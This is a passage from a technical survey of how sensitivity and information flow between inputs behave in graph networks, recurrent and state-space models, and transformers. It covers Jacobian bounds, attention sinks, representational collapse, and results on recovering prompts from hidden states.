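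Several architectures were trained with 10 to 200 sources and vectors of 256 or 1,024 components, and the best result from three learning rates was kept. The accuracy of message-passing networks fell as the number of sources grew. The best of them was GAT, which computes attention weights for a node's neighbours. With 1,024-component vectors it reached 90% accuracy at 200 sources, but it was hard to train. A Set Transformer, which ignores the edges and lets all nodes attend to each other, was 100% accurate at every size. In one comparison, it reached 92% accuracy in fewer than 10 passes through the training data, while GAT needed more than 100.

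Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica object that the task does contain a topological bottleneck, which may have affected the conclusions. They are right when there is one central node, because removing it disconnects every source from every target. But Mishayev and colleagues also tried up to 20 central nodes, each connected to all sources and targets. With 100 sources, increasing the central nodes from one to 20 lowers the effective resistance from 2 to 0.1, but the derivative in an averaging network only rises from 1/402 to 1/211. GCN performed worse with several central nodes than with one. The central nodes all receive the same messages and compute the same vector, so the extra routes carry no new information to the targets.

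A virtual node has much the same limitation. It shortens long distances to two steps, which can help on a ring. Here the distance is already two, so the virtual node acts like another central node. Adding one improved GCN's accuracy at some sizes, but GCN still failed with many sources.

The transformer avoids the central node. Each target can compare its identifier with every source's and give nearly all its attention to the match. With 200 sources there are 401 nodes, and if the matching source's score is 10 higher than every other score, it receives 98% of the weight. The target's sensitivity to that source need not fall as the graph grows. GAT also computes its weights from the input, but each target has only the central node as a neighbour, so it can't select a source directly. Di Giovanni and colleagues point out that their bounds assume fixed edge weights and that attention can reduce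 over-squashing or make it worse. The effect depends on whether attention suppresses irrelevant branches or useful ones.

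## What does sensitivity show between positions in a sequence model?

In a sequence model, the connections between positions are known in advance. A recurrent network is a chain, so an early input can affect a late output only through every state in between. Sensitivity therefore usually fades with distance. A causal transformer connects each position directly to all earlier ones, so sensitivity depends on the attention weights and is often higher for tokens near the start of the text.

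### Products of Jacobians in recurrent networks

Pascanu and colleagues study a recurrent network whose state is

$$h_t = W\sigma(h_{t-1}) + W_{\text{in}}x_t + b,$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each component. By the chain rule, the block from an earlier input $x_k$ to the state $h_t$ is

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_k} = (W D_{t-1})(W D_{t-2}) \cdots (W D_k)\, W_{\text{in}},$$

where $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of $\sigma$ at $h_i$.

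If $\sigma$ is the identity, the factors before $W_{\text{in}}$ multiply to $W^{t-k}$. It vanishes as the gap $t-k$ grows if the spectral radius of $W$ (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) is below 1, and can explode only if that radius is above 1. For a nonlinear $\sigma$ whose slope never exceeds $\gamma$, the product is certain to decay if the largest singular value of $W$ is below $1/\gamma$, because each factor then shrinks any change it is applied to. The bound $\gamma$ is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and 1/4 for the sigmoid.

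The first version of the paper by Pascanu and colleagues used the largest eigenvalue in the nonlinear case too, which is wrong. Take a ReLU network with no inputs or biases and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0 and $W^2 = 0$, so a linear network would lose all information about its initial state within two steps. But from the state (1, −1), the ReLU sets the second component to zero, and the next states are (2, −2) and (4, −4). Sensitivity to the first component doubles at every step. The largest singular value of $W$ is 4, so the corrected condition does not guarantee decay.

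*On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017) notes that any gain in $W$ compounds exponentially because a recurrent network uses the same $W$ at every step. Pascanu and colleagues discuss one remedy, the LSTM, a recurrent network with units that feed back to themselves with a weight of exactly 1. A change can persist along that connection while learned gates control what enters and leaves.

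### Recency in state-space models

State-space models are recurrent networks with a linear memory update. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, write the update for one input channel as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, b_t(x_t), \qquad y_t = c_t(h_t).$$

In many current models, $A_t$ is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. Mamba, a widely used design, computes these entries from the current token. The rate of forgetting therefore depends on the token, but no entry can reach 1.

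A change to $x_s$ changes the memory at step $s$, and each later step multiplies that change by entries below 1. If the largest entry is $A_{\max}$, the sensitivity of $y_t$ to $x_s$ is at most a constant times $A_{\max}^{\,t-s}$. The theorem guarantees exponential decay, but the rate depends on $A_{\max}$. Over 1,000 tokens, an entry of 0.99 leaves 0.00004 of a change, while an entry of 0.999 leaves 0.37.

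Wang and colleagues measured how sensitivity decays with the distance between positions in Mamba models of several sizes. The logarithm of the sensitivity fell roughly in a straight line with distance, as exponential decay predicts. This was already true before training, so the models' bias towards recent tokens can't come only from their training text.

Trained models behave consistently with these measurements. Wang and colleagues hid a false statement in a long document and asked two language models with 7 billion parameters to retrieve it. Mistral, a transformer, was equally accurate wherever the statement appeared, but a Mamba model was less accurate when it was near the beginning. The two models differ in more than architecture, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

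A test on images was more controlled. Several architectures learned to classify pictures that they read as sequences of 1,024 pixels, with the prediction made after the last pixel. Noise then replaced 32 pixels at one end:

| Accuracy | No noise | First 32 pixels | Last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

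Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so noise in 3% of the image reduced Mamba's accuracy nearly to chance. H3, also a state-space model, lost much less accuracy, which suggests that the strength of the bias varies widely between designs. Wang and colleagues worry that text at the end of a prompt could override safety instructions at the start, though they tested such attacks only on images.

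Adding layers lets a state-space model use information from more distant positions, but it also makes the vectors at different positions more alike. Wang and colleagues propose fixing the decay factor at 1 for one memory entry, to preserve old information, and at 0 for another, to keep the current token distinct. On a recall task with 256 key-value pairs, a standard four-layer Mamba recalled 33.5% of the values and the modified one 81.6%. The modified model recalled 99.9% with 64 pairs, so the fixed size of its memory still limited how much it could store.

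### Counting paths through a causal transformer

A language model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, bound how sensitive that vector, $y_n$, is to each input token. They treat the attention weights as constants and replace each normalisation step with division by a constant. The bound then follows in three steps:

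1. **Attention.** Position $j$ adds a weighted sum of the vectors at positions up to $j$ to its own vector. The weight on position $i$ is $\alpha_{ji}$, so a change at $i$ reaches $j$ with the factor $\bar\alpha_{ji} = \alpha_{ji}/\beta_1 + \delta_{ji}$. Here $\beta_1$ stands for the normalisation, and $\delta_{ji}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, because the residual connection passes on a position's own vector.
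2. **Feed-forward network.** Each position then processes its vector separately. This multiplies a change by at most $1 + \sigma_\psi/\beta_2$, where $\sigma_\psi$ is the largest factor by which the feed-forward network can stretch a change and $\beta_2$ stands for a second normalisation.
3. **Paths.** The causal mask allows only paths that never move to an earlier position. Multiplying the factors along each path and adding up the paths gives

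$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{i \le k_1 \le \cdots \le k_{L-1} \le n} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{n k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1 i}.$$

The constant $C$ collects the feed-forward factors and the final normalisation. The sum is an entry in a product of matrices, as in the walk-based bound for graph networks, but with attention weights instead of fixed edge weights.

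Earlier tokens have more paths to the last position. Take four tokens and two layers in which every position spreads its attention evenly, and leave out residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward networks. In the second layer, the last position gives each position a weight of 1/4. In the first layer, the positions gave the first token weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The total weight of the first token is therefore

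$$\tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14\right) = \tfrac{25}{48}.$$

The same calculation gives the third column of the table. The last column shows what happens if each layer instead averages a position's old vector, from the residual connection, with its attention output:

| Token | Paths | No residual | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25/48 (52%) | 26% |
| 2 | 3 | 13/48 (27%) | 19% |
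| 3 | 2 | 7/48 (15%) | 16% |
| 4 | 1 | 3/48 (6%) | 39% |

The residual connection turns a steady decline into a U shape. Language models often show a similar U in retrieval, doing best with facts near the start or end of a text. Barbero and colleagues attribute the advantage near the start to the number of paths, and the advantage near the end to a learned bias towards recent tokens. In this small example, however, the residual connection alone is enough to favour the last token.

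More layers shift the weight towards the start. After 24 such layers, the first of the four tokens has 99.7% of it, even with the residual connection. Barbero and colleagues generalize this. They prove that if attention is the same in every layer and the constants keep the total weight at 1, the upper bound on the sensitivity to every token but the first goes to zero as the number of layers goes to infinity. They conclude that the sensitivity to the first token goes to 1, but this doesn't follow, because an upper bound of 1 also allows a sensitivity of 0.

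### What the fixed attention weights leave out

In a real transformer, changing a token also changes the attention weights. Let $v_i = Vx_i$ be the value at position $i$, $s_{ni}$ the score that position $n$ gives it, and $o_n = \sum_j \alpha_{nj}v_j$ the output of one attention head. For an earlier position $i$, the full derivative is

$$\frac{\partial o_n}{\partial x_i} = \alpha_{ni}\left[\,V + (v_i - o_n)\left(\frac{\partial s_{ni}}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top}\right].$$

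The first term is the value pathway and the second is the score pathway. The bound keeps only the value pathway. When $i = n$, it also omits the effect of a changed query, which alters all the scores.

The missing term can be larger than the one that remains. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions whose values are 10 and 0, so its output is 5. If a small increase in the first value raises that position's score by the same amount, the derivative of the output with respect to that value is $\tfrac12(1 + 5) = 3$, compared with $\tfrac12$ if the attention weights were fixed. If the score instead falls by a fifth of the increase, the two terms cancel and the derivative is 0. The formula is therefore an upper bound for a transformer with fixed attention weights, but the sensitivity of a real transformer can exceed it.

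Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that they omit these terms for simplicity. They say the omission doesn't affect their two main conclusions, that a token's position matters and that the attention weights matter. This is reasonable, since for earlier tokens both terms contain the factor $\alpha_{ni}$. But the bound doesn't reliably indicate the actual size of a sensitivity. It is probably least reliable for heads that attend to a matching key, because they work by changing their attention weights.

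Normalisation is easier to justify as a constant. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean, it divides a vector $x$ by its typical component size $r$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right).$$

This removes any change along $x$ and divides the rest by $r$. Dividing by a constant no larger than $r$ therefore gives a valid upper bound. But if the vectors grow from layer to layer, the same change has less effect on what each later layer computes, while the residual connection still passes it on in full. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes residual connections as a way to slow mixing, because they add each token's own vector back after every round.

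### Representational collapse

Barbero and colleagues also study whether a transformer can distinguish two long, nearly identical inputs. They compare a sequence of tokens with the same sequence after its last token is repeated once. They prove that the final vectors at the last position of each sequence become arbitrarily close as the shared beginning grows, provided that positional information fades with distance. They call this representational collapse.

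The last positions enter a layer with the same vector because they hold the same token. Their outputs differ only through attention, which takes a weighted average, and one extra token among thousands barely changes that average. The next layer then receives nearly equal vectors, and the same argument applies there.

Suppose 1,000 zeros are followed by either one 1 or two 1s, and the last position attends evenly to all positions and adds the result to its own value. The outputs are about 1.0010 and 1.0020. These are different numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, but language models often use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Both outputs therefore round to exactly 1, and no later layer can recover the difference. In exact arithmetic the outputs would usually remain distinct, consistent with proofs that transformers almost always map different inputs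 to different vectors.

In Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors came close to the limit of precision after about 50 repeated digits. It shrank more slowly with varied digits, and adding commas after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. The theorem may not apply strictly to Gemma, because the effect of the model's positional encoding doesn't always fade with distance. Simulations with untrained attention layers showed the same convergence under several other encodings.

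### Copying and counting in 2024

Barbero and colleagues connected this theory to mistakes that Gemini 1.5 made in 2024. They asked the model for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, or for the first digit of a string that began with a zero. It began to get the last digit wrong at about 300 digits, but did considerably better on the first digit. A hint that the answer was not necessarily 1 helped, and so did replacing the ones with alternating ones and zeros. The model's counting got worse quickly as sequences grew, even when it worked step by step. It output "100" far more often than any other number, which suggests that it was producing a familiar number instead of counting.

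These results fit the theory only loosely. The collapse theorem requires the last digit to be the last token, but here the question followed the digits, and nobody measured Gemini's Jacobian. The effect of the hint also suggests that the zero wasn't always lost. The causal mask prevents a hint placed after the digits from changing the vectors at their positions. If such a hint corrects the answer, those vectors must still have contained the information, and the model had failed to use it.

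Much stronger models have replaced Gemini 1.5, so its failure at 300 digits is weak evidence about current ones. The theorem also doesn't set a length at which every model must fail, since this depends on precision, on how the model splits text into tokens and on its attention. For example, Gemma 2 limits attention in some of its layers to a sliding window of nearby tokens. Barbero and colleagues consider such windows a good remedy, because each average then covers a limited number of tokens, however long the input.

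### Attention to the first token

Many attention heads in trained models put most of their weight on the first token, which is often a marker that opens every text and carries no meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. In the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 78% of heads put an average of more than 80% of their attention on the first token, compared with 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version.

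Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks keep tokens from mixing too much. In the four-token example without residual connections, if every later position gives 80% of its attention to the first token and divides the rest evenly, the last position's weight on the second token falls from 0.27 to 0.024. If the first token's value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing and each position's vector barely changes. The paper describes a head in Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends sharply to a preceding apostrophe when there is one, and otherwise to the first token, which has the smallest value vector.

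To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues replaced "greatest" with "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and measured how much the vectors changed at every position and layer of Gemma 7B, with and without the beginning-of-sequence token. Without it, attention was more even and the change spread much more strongly to other positions. They present the measured change as an estimate of the Jacobian's size, although swapping a word is a finite change and the Jacobian describes infinitesimal ones.

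Removing the marker may have impaired the model as well as removing the sink. The same paper trained small models with the marker always in first position. Without it, their sink disappeared, but their loss also rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so they had practically stopped working as language models. If Gemma reacted similarly, the wider spread could be partly a symptom of general failure. The Gemma experiment also shows only one pair of prompts.

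Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed strong ones and reached a similar loss. Barbero and colleagues had predicted this, since longer texts should cause more mixing. They also predicted stronger sinks in larger models. The Llama models fit this prediction, but they differ in depth, width and number of heads at once. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that sinks reduce mixing, but doesn't establish that this is why models learn them.

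### Influence through intermediate tokens

A position can respond strongly to a token it doesn't attend to. In the four-token example without residual connections, this happens if the last position gives the second no attention in either layer and divides its attention evenly among the other three. After the first layer, the second token has a weight of 1/3 at the third position. The last position gives the third a weight of 1/3 in the second layer, so the second token still has a weight of 1/9 at the last position.

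Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the indirect paths between two tokens their runway. They derive a path bound for any two positions and layers, and separate out the last step. In that step, the receiving position's attention controls how much it takes from each intermediate position, but it can't remove one token's contribution from an intermediate vector without affecting everything else in that vector.

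Lee and Clark argue that this lets redundant information build up, which they call a runway cascade. If all positions absorb the same content, that content adds the same vector to every key. Each score for a given query then changes by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change, so the attention weights stay the same. The shared content in the values still passes through, because a weighted average of vectors that all contain the same component contains it too.

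Lee and Clark's remedy compares each earlier token with the token just before the receiving position. If the two are similar, it reduces direct attention to the earlier token, on the assumption that indirect paths already carry that token's content. The method adds no trained parameters, and they report consistent improvements in language modelling, in retrieval and on texts longer than those in training. These improvements are only indirect evidence for the cascade, however. They note that other recent methods also reduce attention according to the input, but for different reasons.

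### Jacobian norms before and after training

Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, averages sensitivity over all pairs of positions and over random initial weights. For $n$ positions with $d$ components each, the averaged partial Jacobian norm from layer $l$ to layer $l'$ is

$$\mathcal{J}^{l',l} = \frac{1}{nd}\,\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \frac{\partial h^{(l')}}{\partial h^{(l)}} \right\rVert_F^2.$$

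It equals 1 if the layers in between leave every vector unchanged. The analysis covers image transformers, where each position attends to all others, roughly evenly at the start.

How fast this norm grows depends on normalisation. With standard layer normalisation, block $b$ (an attention layer and a feed-forward layer) multiplies the norm by about $1 + c/b$, so the norm grows as a power of depth. Some recent models replace normalisation with a function like the hyperbolic tangent, which raises the factor to about $1 + c/\sqrt{b}$. With $c = 1/2$, 100 blocks multiply the norm by about 11 with normalisation and by about 6,200 without it. Alekseev found that measurements in a deep network were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the theory in the middle and later blocks. In training tests, models without normalisation were more sensitive to depth and initial weights.

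But this norm is a poor measure of influence between positions. If attention spreads a change evenly over 1,000 positions, each receives one thousandth of it, and the squares of these effects add up to only one thousandth of the original change squared. In Alekseev's simplified theory, attention layers therefore leave the norm unchanged, even though they make every position respond to every other.

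Training changes the Jacobian in ways that a single norm can't capture. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* multiplies the exact layer Jacobians in each of three language models and computes the effective rank of the product, which measures how evenly its squared singular values are distributed. In Llama 3.1 8B the effective rank is 6.7, out of a possible 4,096. In OLMo 3 7B it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards.

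The paper's conclusion that only about seven directions in Llama "survive end-to-end" is too strong. A low effective rank shows that a few directions dominate the response, but the others may still affect the output. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 100 and 4,095 of 1 has an effective rank of about 20, yet it is invertible and shrinks nothing. These Jacobians also map a position's vector to the same position's vector in later layers, so they don't measure how strongly a model responds to earlier tokens.

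## Does higher sensitivity mean that more information gets through?

Higher sensitivity doesn't by itself mean that more information gets through. The information an output carries about an input also depends on how widely the input varies, how much noise there is and what else affects the output. Without noise, even an output that barely changes with the input can be enough to identify it.

### Bits through a noisy channel

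The entropy $H(X)$ of a random quantity $X$ is the uncertainty about its value, in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 3 bits for a choice among eight equally likely values. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the average reduction in this uncertainty when someone learns $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. For continuous quantities, the differential entropy $h$ replaces the entropy $H$. A Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ has $h = \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, whatever its mean.

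The simplest noisy network is $Y = aX + Z$, where the input $X$ and the noise $Z$ are independent Gaussians with standard deviations $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Z$. Its Jacobian is the slope $a$. The mutual information follows in three steps:

1. $Y$ is Gaussian with variance $a^2\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2$, so $h(Y) = \tfrac12\log_2\bigl(2\pi e(a^2\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2)\bigr)$.
2. Someone who knows $X$ is uncertain only about the noise, so $h(Y \mid X) = \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\sigma_Z^2)$.
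3. Subtracting gives

$$I(X;Y) = \frac12\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{a^2\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_Z^2}\right).$$

The slope matters only in combination with the variances of the signal and the noise. For an input of variance 1:

| Slope | Standard deviation of noise | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.33 bits |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 bits |

The channel with a slope of 10 is 100 times as sensitive, but its output carries less than a sixth as much information. Rescaling the noisy output changes the slope but not the information. If the noise stays fixed, a larger slope does let more information through, but the gain is only logarithmic. Doubling the slope from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 1 bit.

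For a whole Jacobian block with independent inputs of variance 1 and independent noise on each output, the information is

$$I = \frac12\sum_i \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{s_i^2}{\sigma_Z^2}\right),$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values of the block. Take two of the blocks used earlier to compare norms, the identity matrix with four rows and the block with a single entry of 3. Their Frobenius norms are 2 and 3.

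| Standard deviation of noise | Identity | Single entry of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3 bits | 4.9 bits |
| 1 | 2.0 bits | 1.7 bits |
| 10 | 0.029 bits | 0.062 bits |

With weak noise, the identity carries far more information because it uses four separate components. With strong noise, the order reverses because each term in the sum is nearly proportional to $s_i^2$, and the $s_i^2$ add up to the squared Frobenius norm. So the Frobenius norm is a reliable guide to information only when the noise is much stronger than the signal.

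### Competing inputs

Other inputs can hide an input as effectively as noise can. Suppose a network adds $N$ independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, plus noise of variance 0.01:

$$Y = X_1 + \dots + X_N + Z.$$

The derivative with respect to every input is 1. But for someone who wants to know $X_1$, the other $N-1$ inputs are noise too, so

$$I(X_1;Y) = \frac12\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{N - 1 + 0.01}\right).$$

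| Inputs | Derivative for each | Information about one input | Information about all inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.33 bits | 3.33 bits |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 bits | 3.83 bits |
| 10 | 1 | 0.076 bits | 4.98 bits |
| 100 | 1 | 0.007 bits | 6.64 bits |

As $N$ grows, the output gives more information about the inputs as a group, through their sum, but almost none about any one of them. The derivative doesn't show this because it measures the effect of changing $X_1$ while the other inputs stay fixed. Someone who knew the other inputs could subtract them from the output and learn 3.33 bits about $X_1$, however large $N$ is. The influence distribution does at least reflect the presence of the other inputs, since each input's share is $1/N$.

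### Networks without noise

Most trained networks compute the same output every time they receive the same input, so there is no noise term $Z$. This makes mutual information awkward to use, because it is infinite for any nonzero slope and zero for a slope of zero. For example, $Y = 0.001X$ determines $X$ exactly, just as $Y = 1000X$ does, and specifying a continuous $X$ exactly takes infinitely many bits.

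*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in whole networks. If the activation function is strictly increasing, like the hyperbolic tangent, the mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is infinite. If the input is discrete, the mutual information equals the input's entropy for all weights except a set of zero volume. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is therefore 12 bits before, during and after training.

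Earlier studies nonetheless reported that this information falls during training. They sorted each neuron's output into bins before estimating the information, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the estimates approach the constant 12 bits as the bins shrink. The binned estimates instead measured how closely the outputs for different inputs cluster.

Adding noise to every hidden neuron makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely affected accuracy (51 validation errors, compared with 50 without noise), while 0.5 led to about 2,200 errors. But the mutual information also depends on how much noise the researcher adds, and the number of samples needed to estimate it grows exponentially with the width of the layer. In one experiment, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, although the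 estimate was already stable at 4 million.

Goldfeld and colleagues also study a single noisy neuron that computes $\tanh(wx + b)$ for four inputs: −3, −1, 1 and 3. With noise of 0.01, $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, the four outputs are far enough apart to identify the input, which takes 2 bits. With $w = 5$, the slope is below 0.001 at all four inputs, and the outputs for 1 and 3 differ by only 0.0001, as do those for −1 and −3. The noise hides these differences, but the output still reveals whether the input was positive, which is 1 bit. For discrete inputs, the amount of information that gets through depends on the distance between outputs relative to the noise, and the slope at the inputs may be a poor guide to that distance.

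*How Wide and How Deep?* (You, Zheng and Cartlidge, 2025) treats a graph network as a channel and calculates its capacity from its width and depth. In its formula, a layer adds $\tfrac12\ln(n w \sigma_S^2)$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, $w$ the width of the previous layer and $\sigma_S^2$ a variance that depends on the graph. The model contains no noise, so the formula gives the largest possible entropy of the final vectors, not the capacity of a channel. Multiplying the vectors by 10 would raise this entropy by 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) without adding any information. The formula also lets an extra layer increase capacity whenever $nw\sigma_S^2$ is above 1, although further processing can never add information about an input. The paper reports consistent improvements on nine datasets from choosing width and depth by its method, which supports using the method to size a network but doesn't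 show that the capacity measures information in bits.

### Recovering a prompt from a language model

Text consists of discrete tokens, so a language model without noise may retain its whole input even where its sensitivity is tiny. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this is almost always the case in exact arithmetic. Two different prompts give different vectors at the last position, with probability one, under these conditions:

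- The model is a causal transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- All its components are real-analytic, which includes the GELU but not the ReLU.
- Its initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof concerns the weights:

1. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is an analytic function of the weights.
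2. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of zero volume. Some weights do separate the prompts. For example, an attention head can focus on the first token where they differ. So the set of weights at which the prompts collide has zero volume.
3. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights at which any pair collides also have zero volume, and random initial weights almost surely avoid them.
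4. A gradient descent step is locally invertible outside a set of zero volume, so it can't move the weights onto a collision with positive probability.

The size of the sensitivity doesn't matter in this argument, since any difference between two vectors counts, however small. In the three-node averaging network, the output at $v$ is $\tfrac16x_u + \tfrac5{12}x_w + \tfrac5{12}x_v$. If every input is 0 or 1 and only one of $x_w$ and $x_v$ is 1, the output doesn't reveal which, because their coefficients are equal. Changing the coefficient of $x_w$ from 0.4167 to 0.42 gives all eight possible inputs different outputs, so a single number stores all three bits. But some of these outputs are only 0.0033 apart, so a little noise would make them indistinguishable.

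Collisions occur if two tokens have identical embeddings, or if rounding makes two vectors equal. The result also doesn't apply to arbitrary continuous inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that many of a transformer's operations, including normalisation, map different vectors to the same one, and that language models are invertible only when the inputs are restricted to actual text.

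Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs per model, and found none in any of the six models they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two final vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended each token in the vocabulary in turn to each prompt, and again found no collisions. For Gemma 3 1B, this second test compared more than 343 billion pairs.

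These tests provide little evidence about weak influence over long distances. The 343 billion pairs differ only in their last token, which has the most direct effect on the last position. The 100,000 prompts come from ordinary text and code, so most pairs differ in many places. A harder test would compare long prompts that differ in one early token, or nearly identical prompts like those that cause representational collapse.

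Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts exactly, using an algorithm called SIPIT that takes the vectors at every position in one layer. Starting at the first position, it tries tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, then moves to the next position, using the tokens it has already recovered. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. Because SIPIT needs only the effect of each token on its own position, this doesn't show that distant tokens are easy to recover. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise notes that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, but that computing it is difficult.

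The distance between vectors determines how much noise recovery can tolerate. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proves that no two prompts in a set can collide if every vector moves by less than half the smallest distance between them. If rounding moves each of 4,096 components by at most half a step, the whole vector moves by at most 32 times the step size. With a smallest distance of 0.62, steps below about 0.0097 are therefore safe. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions without rounding or with 8-bit activations, and a few with 4-bit activations. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding weights only changes the function the model computes, whereas rounding activations can make two different vectors equal. Von Strauss also found that, for the hardest pairs, separation relative to the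 number of differing tokens shrank as prompts got longer.

A model may also store information that barely affects its predictions. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, took the middle-layer vectors of ten language models and found the 128 directions in which small changes most affect the next-token prediction. These directions held about as much of the difference between prompts as 128 random directions would, or roughly 18% of the distance in a vector with 4,096 components. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient, so most of what distinguishes prompts seems to lie in directions that have little effect on the prediction. The 99% figure is probably too high, because Bell estimated it from 200 examples, whose gradients span at most 200 directions. In GPT-2 models, with ten times as many examples, the share was only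 53% to 58%.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the injectivity proof from hidden vectors to next-token probabilities. It would then be possible to identify an early token from these probabilities, given enough decimal places, even if they hardly respond to it. Retaining information in this sense is much weaker than being able to use it.

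### Storing many neighbours in one vector

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *GLSTM*, designed a task to study limited storage (capacity over-squashing) without low sensitivity (sensitivity over-squashing). In this task, a graph network has to store a lot of information and then use one piece of it. Existing tests didn't separate the two problems. In the ring task, only one node has anything to transmit, so storage is never a problem. In Alon and Yahav's test, information travels from the leaves of a binary tree to its root. A larger tree has more to store but also needs more layers, and sensitivity drops quickly.

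In the Neighbor Associative Recall task, a graph has $N + 3$ nodes. A central node is connected to $N$ neighbours and to an intermediate node, which is connected to a query node. Each neighbour has its own key and one of $N$ possible values, chosen at random. The query node holds a copy of one neighbour's key, and the central node has to output that neighbour's value. The central and intermediate nodes start with zeros.

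Two message-passing layers are enough to put the keys, values and query within range of the central node. The keys and values arrive in the first layer, but the query arrives only in the second, so the node can't use it to choose which value to keep after the first layer. In an ordinary graph network, the neighbours send messages again in the second layer, but they haven't received the query either, so they can't help select the answer.

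With $N$ neighbours, there are $N^N$ ways to assign values to the keys, so storing one assignment takes $N\log_2 N$ bits, or 24 bits for eight neighbours and 64 for sixteen. A vector of 128 32-bit numbers has 4,096 bits, which is more than enough. A network of this width is limited instead by how much it can, once trained, write into the vector in a form it can later read, which is what Blayney and colleagues mean by "capacity".

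They compared GCN with their own gLSTM, which gives each node a matrix as a second memory. Leaving out its gates and normalisation, the central node of gLSTM stores the sum of the products $v_n k_n^\top$ of each neighbour's value vector and key vector. Multiplying this matrix by the query vector $q$ gives

$$\Bigl(\sum_n v_n k_n^\top\Bigr) q = \sum_n (k_n \cdot q)\, v_n.$$

If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and $q$ equals one of them, every term vanishes except the matching value. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ such keys. As this predicts, gLSTM's accuracy was perfect until the number of neighbours reached the dimension of its memory, then declined gradually. Even the largest GCN's accuracy began to fall at eight neighbours. A lack of depth didn't cause this, because a GCN with 128 components did best with two layers. The comparison doesn't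 completely isolate the effect of the matrix memory, because each network used the aggregation that suited it better. gLSTM used k-hop aggregation, which kept the neighbours out of the second layer.

Blayney and colleagues then measured the L1 norm of the Jacobian block from each neighbour's input to the central node's output. In GCN, the average norm rose steadily back to its initial level above 16 neighbours, but accuracy didn't recover. In gLSTM, the norm tended to keep rising past the number of neighbours at which accuracy began to fall. The experiment is good evidence that a network can run out of usable storage while its output still responds to every input.

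The same trends appeared in a second version of the task, where each value was a vector of 16 random numbers and the output had 16 components regardless of $N$. The fixed output size matters because in the first version the central node outputs one score for each possible value, so with more neighbours the L1 norm might rise just because it adds up more entries.

### Relevant and irrelevant neighbours

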